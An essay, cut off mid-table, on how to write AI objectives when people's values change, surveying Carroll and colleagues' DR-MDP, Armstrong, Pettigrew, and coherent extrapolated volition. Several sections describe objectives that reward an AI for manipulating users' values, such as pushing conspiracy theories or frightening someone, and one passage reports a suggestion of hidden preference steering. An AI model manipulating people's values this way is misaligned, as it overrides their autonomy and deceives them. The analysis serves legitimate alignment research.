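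*Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (Sun and Goodwin, 2020) is the main study of what people want for themselves. In it, 800 people rated their own traits and said how much they wanted to change each one, on a scale from −2 (much less than now) to +2 (much more), and 958 people who knew them well answered the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits such as honesty and fairness than in traits such as anxiety and productiveness, even after the analysis controlled for current trait levels. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that in one of the samples, 48% of participants included becoming less anxious in their top three goals, while 9% included becoming more compassionate and 3% included becoming more moral in general.

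A ranking like this shows what people want most, and a person can want to be more honest without putting it in her top three. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, surveyed 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults and found that on average they wanted more of all 24 character strengths, including kindness. A strength's link with well-being predicted how much people wanted more of it, but how moral it was did not. The first sample had signed up for a programme to increase their well-being, which may have strengthened that pattern. Similarly, *What's In It for Me?*, a 2025 preprint of four preregistered studies in the UK, attributes the low priority of moral improvement to beliefs that it would be worse for people's well-being than other improvements. Judging by questions about traits, own-change preferences about moral values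 therefore seem to be common but weak. Traits are only a rough guide to values, since a person can be anxious or sociable whatever she cares about.

People may also misjudge how moral they are. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019) that in Sun and Goodwin's data, participants' ratings of their own general morality barely correlated with ratings by people who knew them well. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.10 in the two samples, neither statistically significant, while those for non-moral traits were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. The acquaintances' moral ratings averaged about 4.5 out of 5, so they had little room to vary, which would make any correlation hard to detect. But if the mismatch is real, an AI can learn little about whether people need to become more moral by asking them.

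Of these results, the acquaintances' answers come closest to measuring what people want for others' values. The acquaintances wanted the participants to change in similar ways to how the participants wanted to change, but to a lesser extent, and moral change was again a low priority. This seems to conflict with the remark in London Business School's *People don't prioritise morality* that we want other people to be good. The two may be compatible, because the acquaintances already thought highly of the people who had nominated them and might have asked more of strangers or political opponents. The study also didn't measure whether the acquaintances wanted the participants' values to become more like their own, which a convergence preference would require.

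The choice between fixed and following targets depends partly on how much people expect their own values to change. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* proposes that these expectations come partly from beliefs about how people in general change with age. Ana's forecast of her own values may therefore reflect her beliefs about ageing more than anything particular to her. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported that people expect to change less over the next ten years than people report having changed over the last ten. The gap could arise because people underestimate future change or because they exaggerate past change. If they underestimate future change, Ana will think that a fixed target and a following one lead to nearly the same result, and will choose between them carelessly. An AI can reduce this risk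 by giving her a specific number, as in the case where she comes to hold 0.5, instead of asking her to imagine that she might change.

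## Writing a wish to change one's own values into an objective

Luis is one of the six people in the running example who are at 0.2. He wishes he cared more about animals and would like to be at 0.5, but without help he will drift only to 0.3 over ten years. An AI could help him reach 0.5. Whether its objective gives it a reason to help depends on the evaluating standpoint, because Luis as he is now, Luis after the change, and Luis as he would have been without the AI may score the help differently.

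### A model in which values can move

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of an AI's decisions to cover cases like this. Their extension, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they score events
- A, the actions open to the AI
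- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state of the world and the mind, given the present ones and the AI's action
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that the person gives to a step when their mind is in state θ

At each step the AI acts, and the world and the person's mind change as T describes. Each step has a score for every state of mind in Θ, rather than the single score it has in the standard model.

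A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation, and it is best by a given θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ. If a single policy is best by every θ that the person could reach, it doesn't matter which θ is used to judge. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists. Someone then has to supply a function U(ξ) that scores a whole history ξ of world states, states of mind and actions.

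Bob and the conspiracy theories are a case of normative ambiguity, in which his original values and his values as a believer favor opposite policies. By his original values, Bob gives 10 to each step where the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each step where it shows him conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to being shown the theories. Showing him the theories makes him a believer or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his original values. Over H steps, never showing him the theories totals 10H by his original values and −100H by a believer's, while always showing them totals −100H and +100H respectively.

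Suppose the objective scores each step by the values Bob holds when it begins. Always showing him the theories then totals

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

compared with 10H for leaving him alone. With a horizon of two steps, influence loses by 0 to 20. With three it wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with every further step.

One might reply that −100 is not negative enough for something Bob dreads. Over ten steps, his first score would have to be below −800 to protect him. But if his original self may adjust its scores to get its way, the believer may do the same, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that the two selves use the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

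Carroll and colleagues prove a result that extends beyond Bob's case. It covers problems with two states of mind, no chance events and no way back after the change. In these problems, an AI that scores each moment by the values the person holds at that moment will favour causing the change if its horizon is long enough and the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it.

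Shortening the horizon does not reliably prevent influence. In one constructed case, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1 step, possible but not worthwhile from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16. Some influence, such as clickbait, brings immediate reward. A short horizon also rules out slow kinds of help, such as help with Luis's change, which takes ten years.

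### Scoring by the values someone starts with

If the objective uses Bob's initial values throughout, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his values, the best policy is to keep showing them to him. If he then returned to his original values, the AI would have reason to convert him again. Relearning his values from time to time might not help, because a believer would again ask for conspiracy theories.

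This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Luis's case is milder, but an AI that scored everything by his values at 0.2 would have no reason to help him unless those scores somehow included his wish to change.

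An AI that uses someone's initial values can also change that person in a way they will regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. An AI that used his initial values would make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it ran. Like Morty with his vegan values, Derek comes to regret a change he had wanted.

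Scoring by his final values gives a stranger result. The AI's best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop. His old ambition returns before the final evaluation, so he approves of all the years he spent as an unhappy poet.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores they use.

| Objective | Standpoint | What it rewards | How it fails |
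|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each step | Satisfaction at the time | Gives the AI reason to make people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | A history that the person approves of in retrospect | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob is worthwhile even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | Whatever the person wanted at the start | Can lock in those values, or pursue them at the later self's expense, as with Derek |
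| Natural shifts reward | The values that the person would probably have had at each step without the AI | Whatever those values favour | Gives up on improving on that natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at each step, which must develop as they would without the AI | Satisfaction without influence | Forbids even changes that the person wants, and often permits only inaction |
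| Myopic reward | The person's current values, for one step only | Immediate satisfaction | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer selects | Whatever those values favour | Requires the designer to justify the selection, and can still move the person away from those values |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values that the person could reach | Results that are at least as good as inaction by all of them | Often permits only inaction |

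The name ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the values in θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved by some θ without becoming worse by another. In Bob's case, showing him conspiracy theories fails the test because his original values give it −100H, while inaction gets 10H.

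ParetoUD would allow the help if every version of Luis that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. But Θ includes every state of mind that he could reach under any policy, even one that the AI will never use. If the AI could turn Luis into a committed opponent of animal welfare, that version of him would have to approve too. An AI that can change people more therefore needs approval from more hypothetical versions of them.

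ParetoUD can also permit influence by dubious means. In another example from the paper, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because it is at least as good as inaction when judged by any of the values Charlie could come to hold. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

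Leaving aside privileged reward, which depends on what the designer selects, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone. They also do nothing for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. The model for Diana has the same structure and numbers as the one for Bob. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone therefore can't get both results from any general formula that uses only the structure of the problem.

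Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a great deal of inaction from the AI or decide which influence is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unclear what alignment with a person's preferences means once those preferences change, and would instead align a general-purpose assistant with the normative ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant would presumably help Luis and leave Bob alone, but the ideal would still have to include a judgement about which influence is acceptable, which the formulas lack.

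### Why adding the person's mind to the state does not settle it

The ambiguity may look like an artefact of keeping θ separate from the state of the world. Designers could put both into one larger state and use a single reward function,

R(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁).

But on the step that converts Bob, θₜ is his original state of mind and θₜ₊₁ is a believer's. The step's reward is −100 under θₜ and +100 under θₜ₊₁. If designers always use θₜ, that is real-time reward. If they always use θₜ₊₁, the total reward for showing him conspiracy theories is 100H instead of 100H − 200, and converting him is worthwhile even with a horizon of one. The larger state includes both sets of values, but designers still have to choose which set to use for scoring.

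Carroll and colleagues also prove that designers can turn any DR-MDP into a standard problem once they have chosen U. The state has to record the whole history, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U(ξ). Designers can therefore always use a single fixed reward function, but they must first decide how to score the history.

### Putting the wish itself into the score

Nothing so far represents Luis's wish to change his values. Suppose an AI plans his meals, and each plan has a number x between 0 and 1 for how much weight it gives to animals. When Luis's own number is v, he scores the plan at −|x − v|. Whether the AI leaves him to drift or helps him reach 0.5, it can match its plans to his values as they change, for a real-time total of 0. Scored by his initial value of 0.2, a plan of 0.2 every day also totals 0, however his values change. His wish doesn't affect any of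 these totals.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in their model a person can favour influence only indirectly, by giving high scores to the actions that cause it. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, which is close to what Kovařík's function f does. Designers could add f(θ₀, θ_H) to U, where θ₀ is Luis's state of mind at the start and θ_H is his state of mind at the end. If his wish is f = −|v − 0.5|, where v is his number at the end, then leaving him at 0.3 scores −0.2, helping him reach 0.5 scores 0, and persuading him to 0.8 scores −0.3. The AI then has reason to help him reach 0.5 and stop there.

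Designers also have to choose a standpoint for the new term, which can use either the wish Luis starts with or the one he has at the end. If it uses the later wish, the AI can get a perfect score by persuading him to be content at 0.2, because his value then matches his wish. Using his original wish prevents this, but the AI will still push him toward 0.5 if he decides after two years that 0.4 is enough. Ana's wish for others requires the same choice between a fixed target and one that changes with the person's wish.

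### Letting the wish change the weights

Armstrong uses such wishes differently, in a method for combining one person's preferences into a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number. He starts with simple preferences, each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect and has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. The method groups similar preferences, extends them to cover all situations, and adds them up according to their weights. It combines meta-preferences separately in the same way, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the lower-level preferences.

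For example, suppose Luis is choosing between a meat dish and a vegan one. His liking for meat has a weight of 5 and his concern for animals a weight of 3, so on these weights alone he would choose the meat dish. He also has a wish to care more about animals, with strength 3, and an opposing wish not to become fussy about food, with strength 1. The net strength of these meta-preferences is 2. Armstrong doesn't give a formula for the adjustment, so suppose each point of net strength raises the weight of his concern by half its original value. The weight becomes 3 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 6, which is more than 5, so he chooses the vegan dish. If the net strength were only 1, the weight would be 4.5 and he would still choose the meat dish. This fits Armstrong's view that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference.

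An AI with this utility function serves Luis the meals he would choose if he cared more about animals. Luis still doesn't care more, so his wish remains unfulfilled. Armstrong's framework can represent this wish because its utility function covers states of the person as well as states of the world. Armstrong treats "I want to be more generous" partly as an identity preference, a preference about what kind of person to be. Luis's wish could also count as an identity preference, which would give the AI a reason to help him change. But a designer who also used the wish to adjust the weights would be rewarding the AI for it twice.

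Armstrong considers identity preferences more fragile than others and suggests using something close to a minimum, instead of a sum, to combine them. In a sum, enough good meals could compensate for Luis never becoming the person he wants to be. A near-minimum would prevent that, because the combined score could never be much higher than the score of the least satisfied preference.

Some meta-preferences also apply to themselves. A wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it would raise its own weight, and a wish for complex values might lower its own weight because it is simple too. Armstrong avoids this by ranking the meta-preferences and letting each one adjust only those below it. He leaves open how to handle preferences that refer to each other in a circle.

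The result describes Luis at one time or over a short period. Armstrong wants a stable utility function because he expects people's preferences to settle soon anyway, and would rather choose where they settle than leave it to chance. He has also suggested that if the synthesis proved safe, designers might want the AI to subtly move people's preferences toward it, since people tend to reject a machine's account of what they want. The AI would then treat a wish to change as permission for hidden steering, and someone who had asked only for help might well object.

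### Giving past and future selves a share

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a decision together. The value of an outcome o is a weighted average of the values that they give it,

U(o) = α₁U_past(o) + α₂U_present(o) + α₃U_future(o),

where the weights α add up to 1. The future self is the one who would exist in that outcome, so becoming a parent is scored partly by the parent she would become.

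Suppose a woman who now prefers to stay child-free is considering adoption. When she was younger she hoped for a family.

| Self | Weight | Becoming a parent | Staying child-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Present | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Future | 0.3 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 6.6 | 6.9 |

She should stay child-free, but only by a narrow margin. If 0.1 of the weight moves from her present self to her future self, adopting averages 7.0 and staying child-free 6.8, so she should adopt. The designer still has to choose how much weight each standpoint gets, but the method lets them divide it instead of giving it all to one.

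An obvious objection is that she has no reason to act on values she doesn't hold. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* replies that she owes her other selves something like a moral duty, because her decision affects her future selves and her past selves may have made sacrifices that put her where she is. These seem like good reasons to give those selves some weight, but they don't determine how much, and in the example a shift of 0.1 changes the decision. The argument about sacrifice is also weaker for some past selves. Someone who spent years escaping a cult may owe little to the self who joined it.

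L. A. Paul, a philosopher who studies experiences that change what people value, objects that people can't know how much they would value parenthood until they are parents. Pettigrew answers that this is ordinary uncertainty, so the woman doesn't need to know her future values if she can assign probabilities to them. If there is a 60% chance that she would rate parenthood at 9 and a 40% chance that she would rate it at 4, the expected rating is 7, and the average for becoming a parent falls from 6.6 to 6.0. Paul replies that someone who decides this way relies on evidence about other parents, which makes the decision less authentically her own.

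Pettigrew's reply works better for a person deciding alone than for an AI that can influence the result. Suppose an AI could make the later parent rate parenthood at 12 instead of 9. The average for becoming a parent would rise to 7.5, and adoption would win even though the ratings of her past and present selves had not changed. Giving weight to earlier selves limits how much the AI can gain this way, but it can still gain something if the future self has any weight.

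Human advisers face the same problem. A common test counts a nudge as legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worry that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values. Pettigrew takes up this concern and uses his account of changing selves to look for a better test. Someone who nudged Luis toward 0.5 would then also have to consider Luis's values before the nudge, but his wish to change would count only if those values included it.

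### Limits on the whole course of change

Kanwal and Tran focus on preference trajectories, the paths that people's preferences take over time, rather than on single standpoints. They add the person's beliefs and the design of the interaction, such as how the AI frames options, to a model in which the world and the person's preferences change. They separate that design from the AI's own actions because designers and institutions control it directly. The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, within limits. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, although designers would set them.

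They state four of the limits formally:

- Inner coherence limits how much the layers of a person's preferences conflict. The constraint is Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε, where D measures the disagreement at step t, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the amount that designers tolerate.
- Reflective endorsement limits how strongly the person would prefer, looking back from the end, that things had gone some other way that was available.
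- Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences never increases.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences move away from a baseline.

A fifth, empowerment under uncertainty, tells the AI to preserve a person's options when it is unsure what they want.

Together, the limits handle the cases of Bob and Derek better than most of the eight objectives do. Reflective endorsement would allow Bob's conversion, because he is glad of it afterwards, but epistemic integrity would rule it out if the conspiracy theories are false. Derek may have no false beliefs, but he regrets being a poet, so reflective endorsement protects him.

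Luis's case is harder. He wants to reach 0.5, which is 0.2 above the 0.3 he would reach by himself, so a cap of 0.1 on the AI's influence would deny him the change he asked for. A cap of 0.5 would let the AI move him to 0.8. If he was glad to be there and believed nothing false, that outcome might pass every other test. None of the limits refers to the 0.5 he wanted, so the objective could account for it only through the estimate of his well-being.

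Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always passes its test. Their own limits avoid this only if designers can set the tolerances sensibly. They offer the formalism as a starting point, leave the tolerances and most of the measures open, and note that an AI would have to infer preferences and beliefs that it can't observe.

*Moral Change or Noise?* shows how hard this inference can be even with simple data. Over several sessions, two groups of participants came to rely on fewer features of the cases they judged. The trajectory would look the same whether they had stopped considering all the information or had worked out what mattered to them.

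### Is the wish only a conflict among present values?

A sceptic might say that an AI doesn't need to represent a person's wish to change their values, because such a wish is only a conflict among the values they already have. If Luis wholeheartedly preferred to care about animals, he would already care about them. He is like someone whose resolution to eat less conflicts with his appetite. On this view, the AI should look for the best compromise between Luis's present values.

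One answer is that people can want their values to change by a certain process without wanting any particular result. For example, a woman may want to follow whatever diet good studies recommend, including studies she hasn't read. She can't name anything wrong with her present tastes, so it is hard to say which of them conflict. The sceptic can reply that she already values her health and is only open to learning how to protect it, which seems right about diets. The example shows that people can sensibly want to revise their views about means, or to resolve conflicts among their values, but not that they can want new basic values.

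A better test is to offer Luis two pills. One would move him to 0.5, and the other would leave him at 0.2 but remove his wish to be anywhere else. Both would end the conflict, so if that were all he wanted, he would have no reason to prefer either. But Luis would take the first pill and might be appalled by the second.

The sceptic could say that this wish is just a way for Luis's present concern for animals to prevail. Perhaps it is, but then that concern includes a preference about what he will value later, which is an own-change preference. The sceptic may be right about where the wish comes from, but an objective still has to represent which way Luis wants to change. Kanwal and Tran's coherence limit can't do this alone, because either pill would satisfy it. An AI that only had to reduce the conflict between Luis's preferences would have reason to use whichever pill was cheaper.

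## Choosing what a person would value on reflection as the target

Unlike Luis, many people can't name the value they want to reach, because they want to care about the right things but aren't sure what those are. Ana, who is at 0.8, might ask an AI to serve whatever she would value after thinking carefully about animals. The running example assumes that this is 0.6. A real AI would have to work out the value, which isn't defined until someone decides what kind of thinking counts.

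### What a designer has to specify

The phrase "on reflection" leaves at least six things open:

- the starting person, since Ana tonight, after a quarrel with a farmer, may reflect differently from Ana last month
- the information she gets, which could be statistics about farms, film from inside a slaughterhouse, or both
- the process, which could be reading and arguing, or could also include changes to Ana herself, such as more patience or intelligence
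- the length, which could be a weekend or fifty years
- the company, meaning who else takes part and whether they are reflecting too
- the stopping rule, which could be that time has run out, that her view has held steady for a year, or that she says she has finished

Her reflective value v* is then a function of all six,

v* = G(person, information, process, length, company, stopping rule),

and changing any input may change the result. A year among farmers might take Ana to 0.6 and a year among animal activists to 0.9, starting from exactly the same Ana.

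### Ideal advisers

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before AI, because people often want things that are bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. John Stuart Mill's test was to ask someone fully acquainted with two options which one she prefers for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside. Many later philosophers have held that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed.

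Peter Railton's 1986 version treats the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of him would want his actual self to want. The adviser need not recommend his own values. A fully informed Ana might be at 0.6 herself but want the actual Ana to stay at 0.8, because she knows that the actual Ana always does less for animals than she intends. In Kovařík's function, f(0.6, b) would then be highest at b = 0.8. A designer therefore has to choose between the values Ana would hold on reflection and the values her reflective self would want her to have now.

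David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to want to want it, and that values are what people would value if they imagined them as fully as possible. On his account, the slaughterhouse film would matter as well as the statistics. Michael Smith (1994) held that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which includes having desires that fit together. Separately, he expected fully rational people to agree with one another.

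In the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati both doubted that a fully informed version of a person could judge what is good for that person. Sobel argued that such an adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside, but what some lives are like depends on not knowing the others. An Amish woman who has never known another way of living experiences her life differently from someone who remembers hundreds of alternatives. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives would avoid this, but she would still have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and no one can say what state of mind that would leave her in. Rosati argued that people always take in information from some perspective, with particular traits and concerns. Anyone who could absorb all the information might be so different from the actual person that her advice would carry no authority.

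A designer can answer both objections by requiring less than full information. Ana can learn more about farms without knowing what every possible life is like. But full information seemed like a natural stopping point, and without it the designer has to decide how much information is enough.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic challenge. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires before consulting them. A theorist who improves them to get more plausible answers seems to be relying on some other standard already.

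Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions give her an accurate idea of what she is choosing between, without assuming that one flavour is best whatever she thinks of it, and Sobel thinks information does the same for desires generally. He also doubts that the theorists were rigging the result, since their critics complain that no one can tell what a fully informed person would want. Enoch had already conceded that his argument does not apply to theorists who openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value, and *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is his answer to Sobel. Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked the very different roles idealisation can play in such theories.

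Sobel's reply seems right, but it justifies only some of the six choices. It supports telling Ana accurately what farms are like and what a change in the canteen's rule would do. It gives no reason to make her kinder or cleverer, or to prefer the Ana of fifty years from now. A designer who wants to include those changes needs another justification, and the obvious one is that Ana herself wants them.

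### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for AI relies on this justification. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that the first very powerful AI should start by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

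For harder questions, the AI would build a model of each person's mind and estimate what that person would want after four kinds of change:

- They know more, like Fred once he learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking better, so that they see simpler ways to get what they want.
- They are closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, claims that it is to protect others, and is really acting from hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include it.
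- They have developed further in one another's company, because people form their values partly by dealing with others and not alone in a cell.

In principle, the AI approximates what would happen if someone put new knowledge into Fred's mind, had him think for a year, let him grow up for another fifty, and then looked at his opinions. Yudkowsky describes this aim but offers no method for achieving it. The AI then acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, which is why the volition is called "coherent". Whether those wishes would agree is a separate question from how to extrapolate one person's.

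"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of what a person would wish for on reflection. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today. He would readily agree with a wish at short distance, need long education and argument to accept one at medium distance, and find one at long distance incomprehensible.

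These measures weaken the case for doing something more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Imagine that people's very distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that no one today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the uncertainty becomes too great, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

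The last part of the proposal, that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to, is the most relevant to Ana. The AI would first work out which of Fred's desires he would want it to take into account, and then what his volition favours. Ana might want her reflection to include her sympathy for animals but not her wish to impress her vegan friends. Her preferences about reflection would then set some of the inputs to G.

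Those preferences might be mistaken too, so the AI would want to know which ones she would have on reflection. Taken literally this is circular. Yudkowsky replies that the AI can't start from a wiser Ana's idea of wisdom, but it can start from the present one's and repeat the process. In symbols, let A₀ be Ana today and rₖ the method of reflection that Aₖ endorses. Then

Aₖ₊₁ = rₖ(Aₖ),

and the process stops when a further round changes neither the person nor the method. Suppose that Ana today endorses a year of reading, which would take her to 0.7. At 0.7 she would also want to hear from farmers, which would take her to 0.6, and there she would find nothing in the method or her values to change. The AI also has to keep track of how far each round takes her from where she began.

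As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. However, someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be horrified by things that people today consider improvements, and Yudkowsky expects that something about a good future would horrify people now. A judge who rejects whatever shocks her will therefore reject some real moral progress, but if she expects to be shocked, she may let a disaster through.

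*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt successfully and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, could end up empty. With more knowledge and different company, the hunter-gatherer could come to have concerns like the computer scientist's, and it is hard to say whether this would reveal what he had wanted all along or replace it. Yudkowsky's measure of distance would detect this problem but not solve it. He was also tentative about the whole scheme. He changed his mind about part of it within two days of writing the essay, and he presents the proposal as a way of asking people what system they want, which might turn out to be different from the one he proposes.

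### How far to idealise

Armstrong would stop extrapolating much earlier. His synthesis of a person's preferences uses judgements that she makes in ordinary situations or would make after a short prompt. He regards knowing far more and thinking far faster as highly untypical situations. He argues that people can come to endorse almost anything in the wrong conditions, so a long extrapolation may yield values she drifted into or was steered towards by someone else, instead of what she values.

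Armstrong allows some idealisation. If someone wants to date a man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the AI should record that she wants happiness and respect, and discourage the relationship if she is wrong about him. More ambitious reflection counts only if the person wants it to. Suppose Ana's own view, 0.8, has weight 3 and her wish to follow her reflective values, 0.6, has weight 1. A plain weighted average, which is simpler than his method, would be (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.75. If she had no such wish, the result would be 0.8.

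Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, objects that this gives people's present views about reflection too much power. He would worry less about applying the method to someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill, who tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. But many people have meta-preferences that seem terrible. Someone at 0.2 who thinks it disloyal to question his upbringing would stay there, even if his reasons were weak.

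The objection is strongest if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. Wei Dai's example is total hedonic utilitarianism, on which only the total of pleasure minus suffering matters. If that theory is correct and Armstrong's method devotes only a small share of the universe's resources to it, almost everything of value is lost. Dai also fears that an AI would treat something like racism as a basic value because people held it sincerely, even though it was wrong. He would therefore rather not lock in anyone's values before people understand how to do philosophy well, and he thinks avoiding a terrible outcome may require overriding some people's ideas about how to reflect.

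Armstrong has several answers. He would give a person's bad meta-preferences less weight than her ordinary preferences. He thinks moral realism is unlikely, and finds it less coherent the more he works on the subject. But a person who takes it seriously could state what evidence would convince her, and include a conditional preference to follow the moral truth if that evidence appeared. His method would give this preference a lot of weight without letting it override everything else. He is also aiming for an adequate result, because he doesn't think there is an optimal one. MacAskill, for example, might say he could see why someone had built what the method produced for him, though it didn't fit together as he would like.

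Under the first answer, someone has to decide which meta-preferences are bad. That will often be the designer, so Armstrong's method also involves overriding people. Wei Dai's position has a similar difficulty. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people must at some point hand control to a procedure they specified in advance, and a theory of good philosophy would be such a procedure. Wei Dai has a small hope that by then the right method will be clear to most people who think carefully, as it now is in mathematics and science. Otherwise, he says, countries and companies would have to coordinate so that competition did not force anyone to fix values early.

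Stopping early may not avoid philosophy. Wei Dai says he values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. An AI that took this preference as it stands could not apply it to an insect or a computer program. Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning can't yet settle such cases, though he treats them as a problem about what the person's concepts refer to.

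The disagreement depends on how likely it is that there are moral truths to discover, and on whether there will be time to look for them. If there are such truths and people can wait, locking in present values could be a very large mistake. If there are none, locking them in only means that people miss what they might have come to value, and long reflection risks letting values drift without making them more accurate.

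### Why no method of reflection is neutral

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers three sources from which a method of reflection could get its authority if there are no independent moral truths.

One possible standard for reflection is full information, which doesn't depend on the person's attitudes. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines and can't explain why. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and he can't tell whether his other self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information also leaves many conflicts between a person's values unresolved, because knowing everything about two options does not determine how much each matters.

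The second source is the person's current views on how to reflect. This is close to Armstrong's position and to the first round of Yudkowsky's procedure. But she may be as conflicted about methods of reflection as about anything else, and it is unclear why her views on methods should outrank her other values. If a method she trusts would lead her to abandon something she loves, she could reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

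The third is what she would think about reflection after reflecting. Carlsmith points out that almost any process can pass this test, because even someone brainwashed by a cult may describe the experience as seeing the light. The stopping condition Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ has the same problem, since a fanatic can meet it as easily as a sage. Adding checks helps only so much, because there is no natural place to stop. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years make a good panel, a hundred copies thinking for a million would presumably make a better one.

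In one of his examples, a novel with no false claims or errors of logic reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would be glad afterwards to have read it. Calling the change brainwashing or insight means siding with either her present or her later values, and an AI planning her reflection also has to take a side when it decides whether to include the book.

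Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers they are free to ignore. Past a certain point, a person is choosing what to value rather than discovering it. For an AI, this means that part of v* may not exist until Ana makes that choice. In that case, even a perfect model of her present mind could only predict what she would choose under conditions the AI had picked.

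### When reflection could end in more than one place

Suppose the AI concludes that Ana's reflection would end at 0.6 with probability 0.7 and at 0.9 with probability 0.3. It needs one number to act on, and the choice depends on how the designer measures error.

| Target | Expected distance | Expected squared distance | Worst-case distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.3 |
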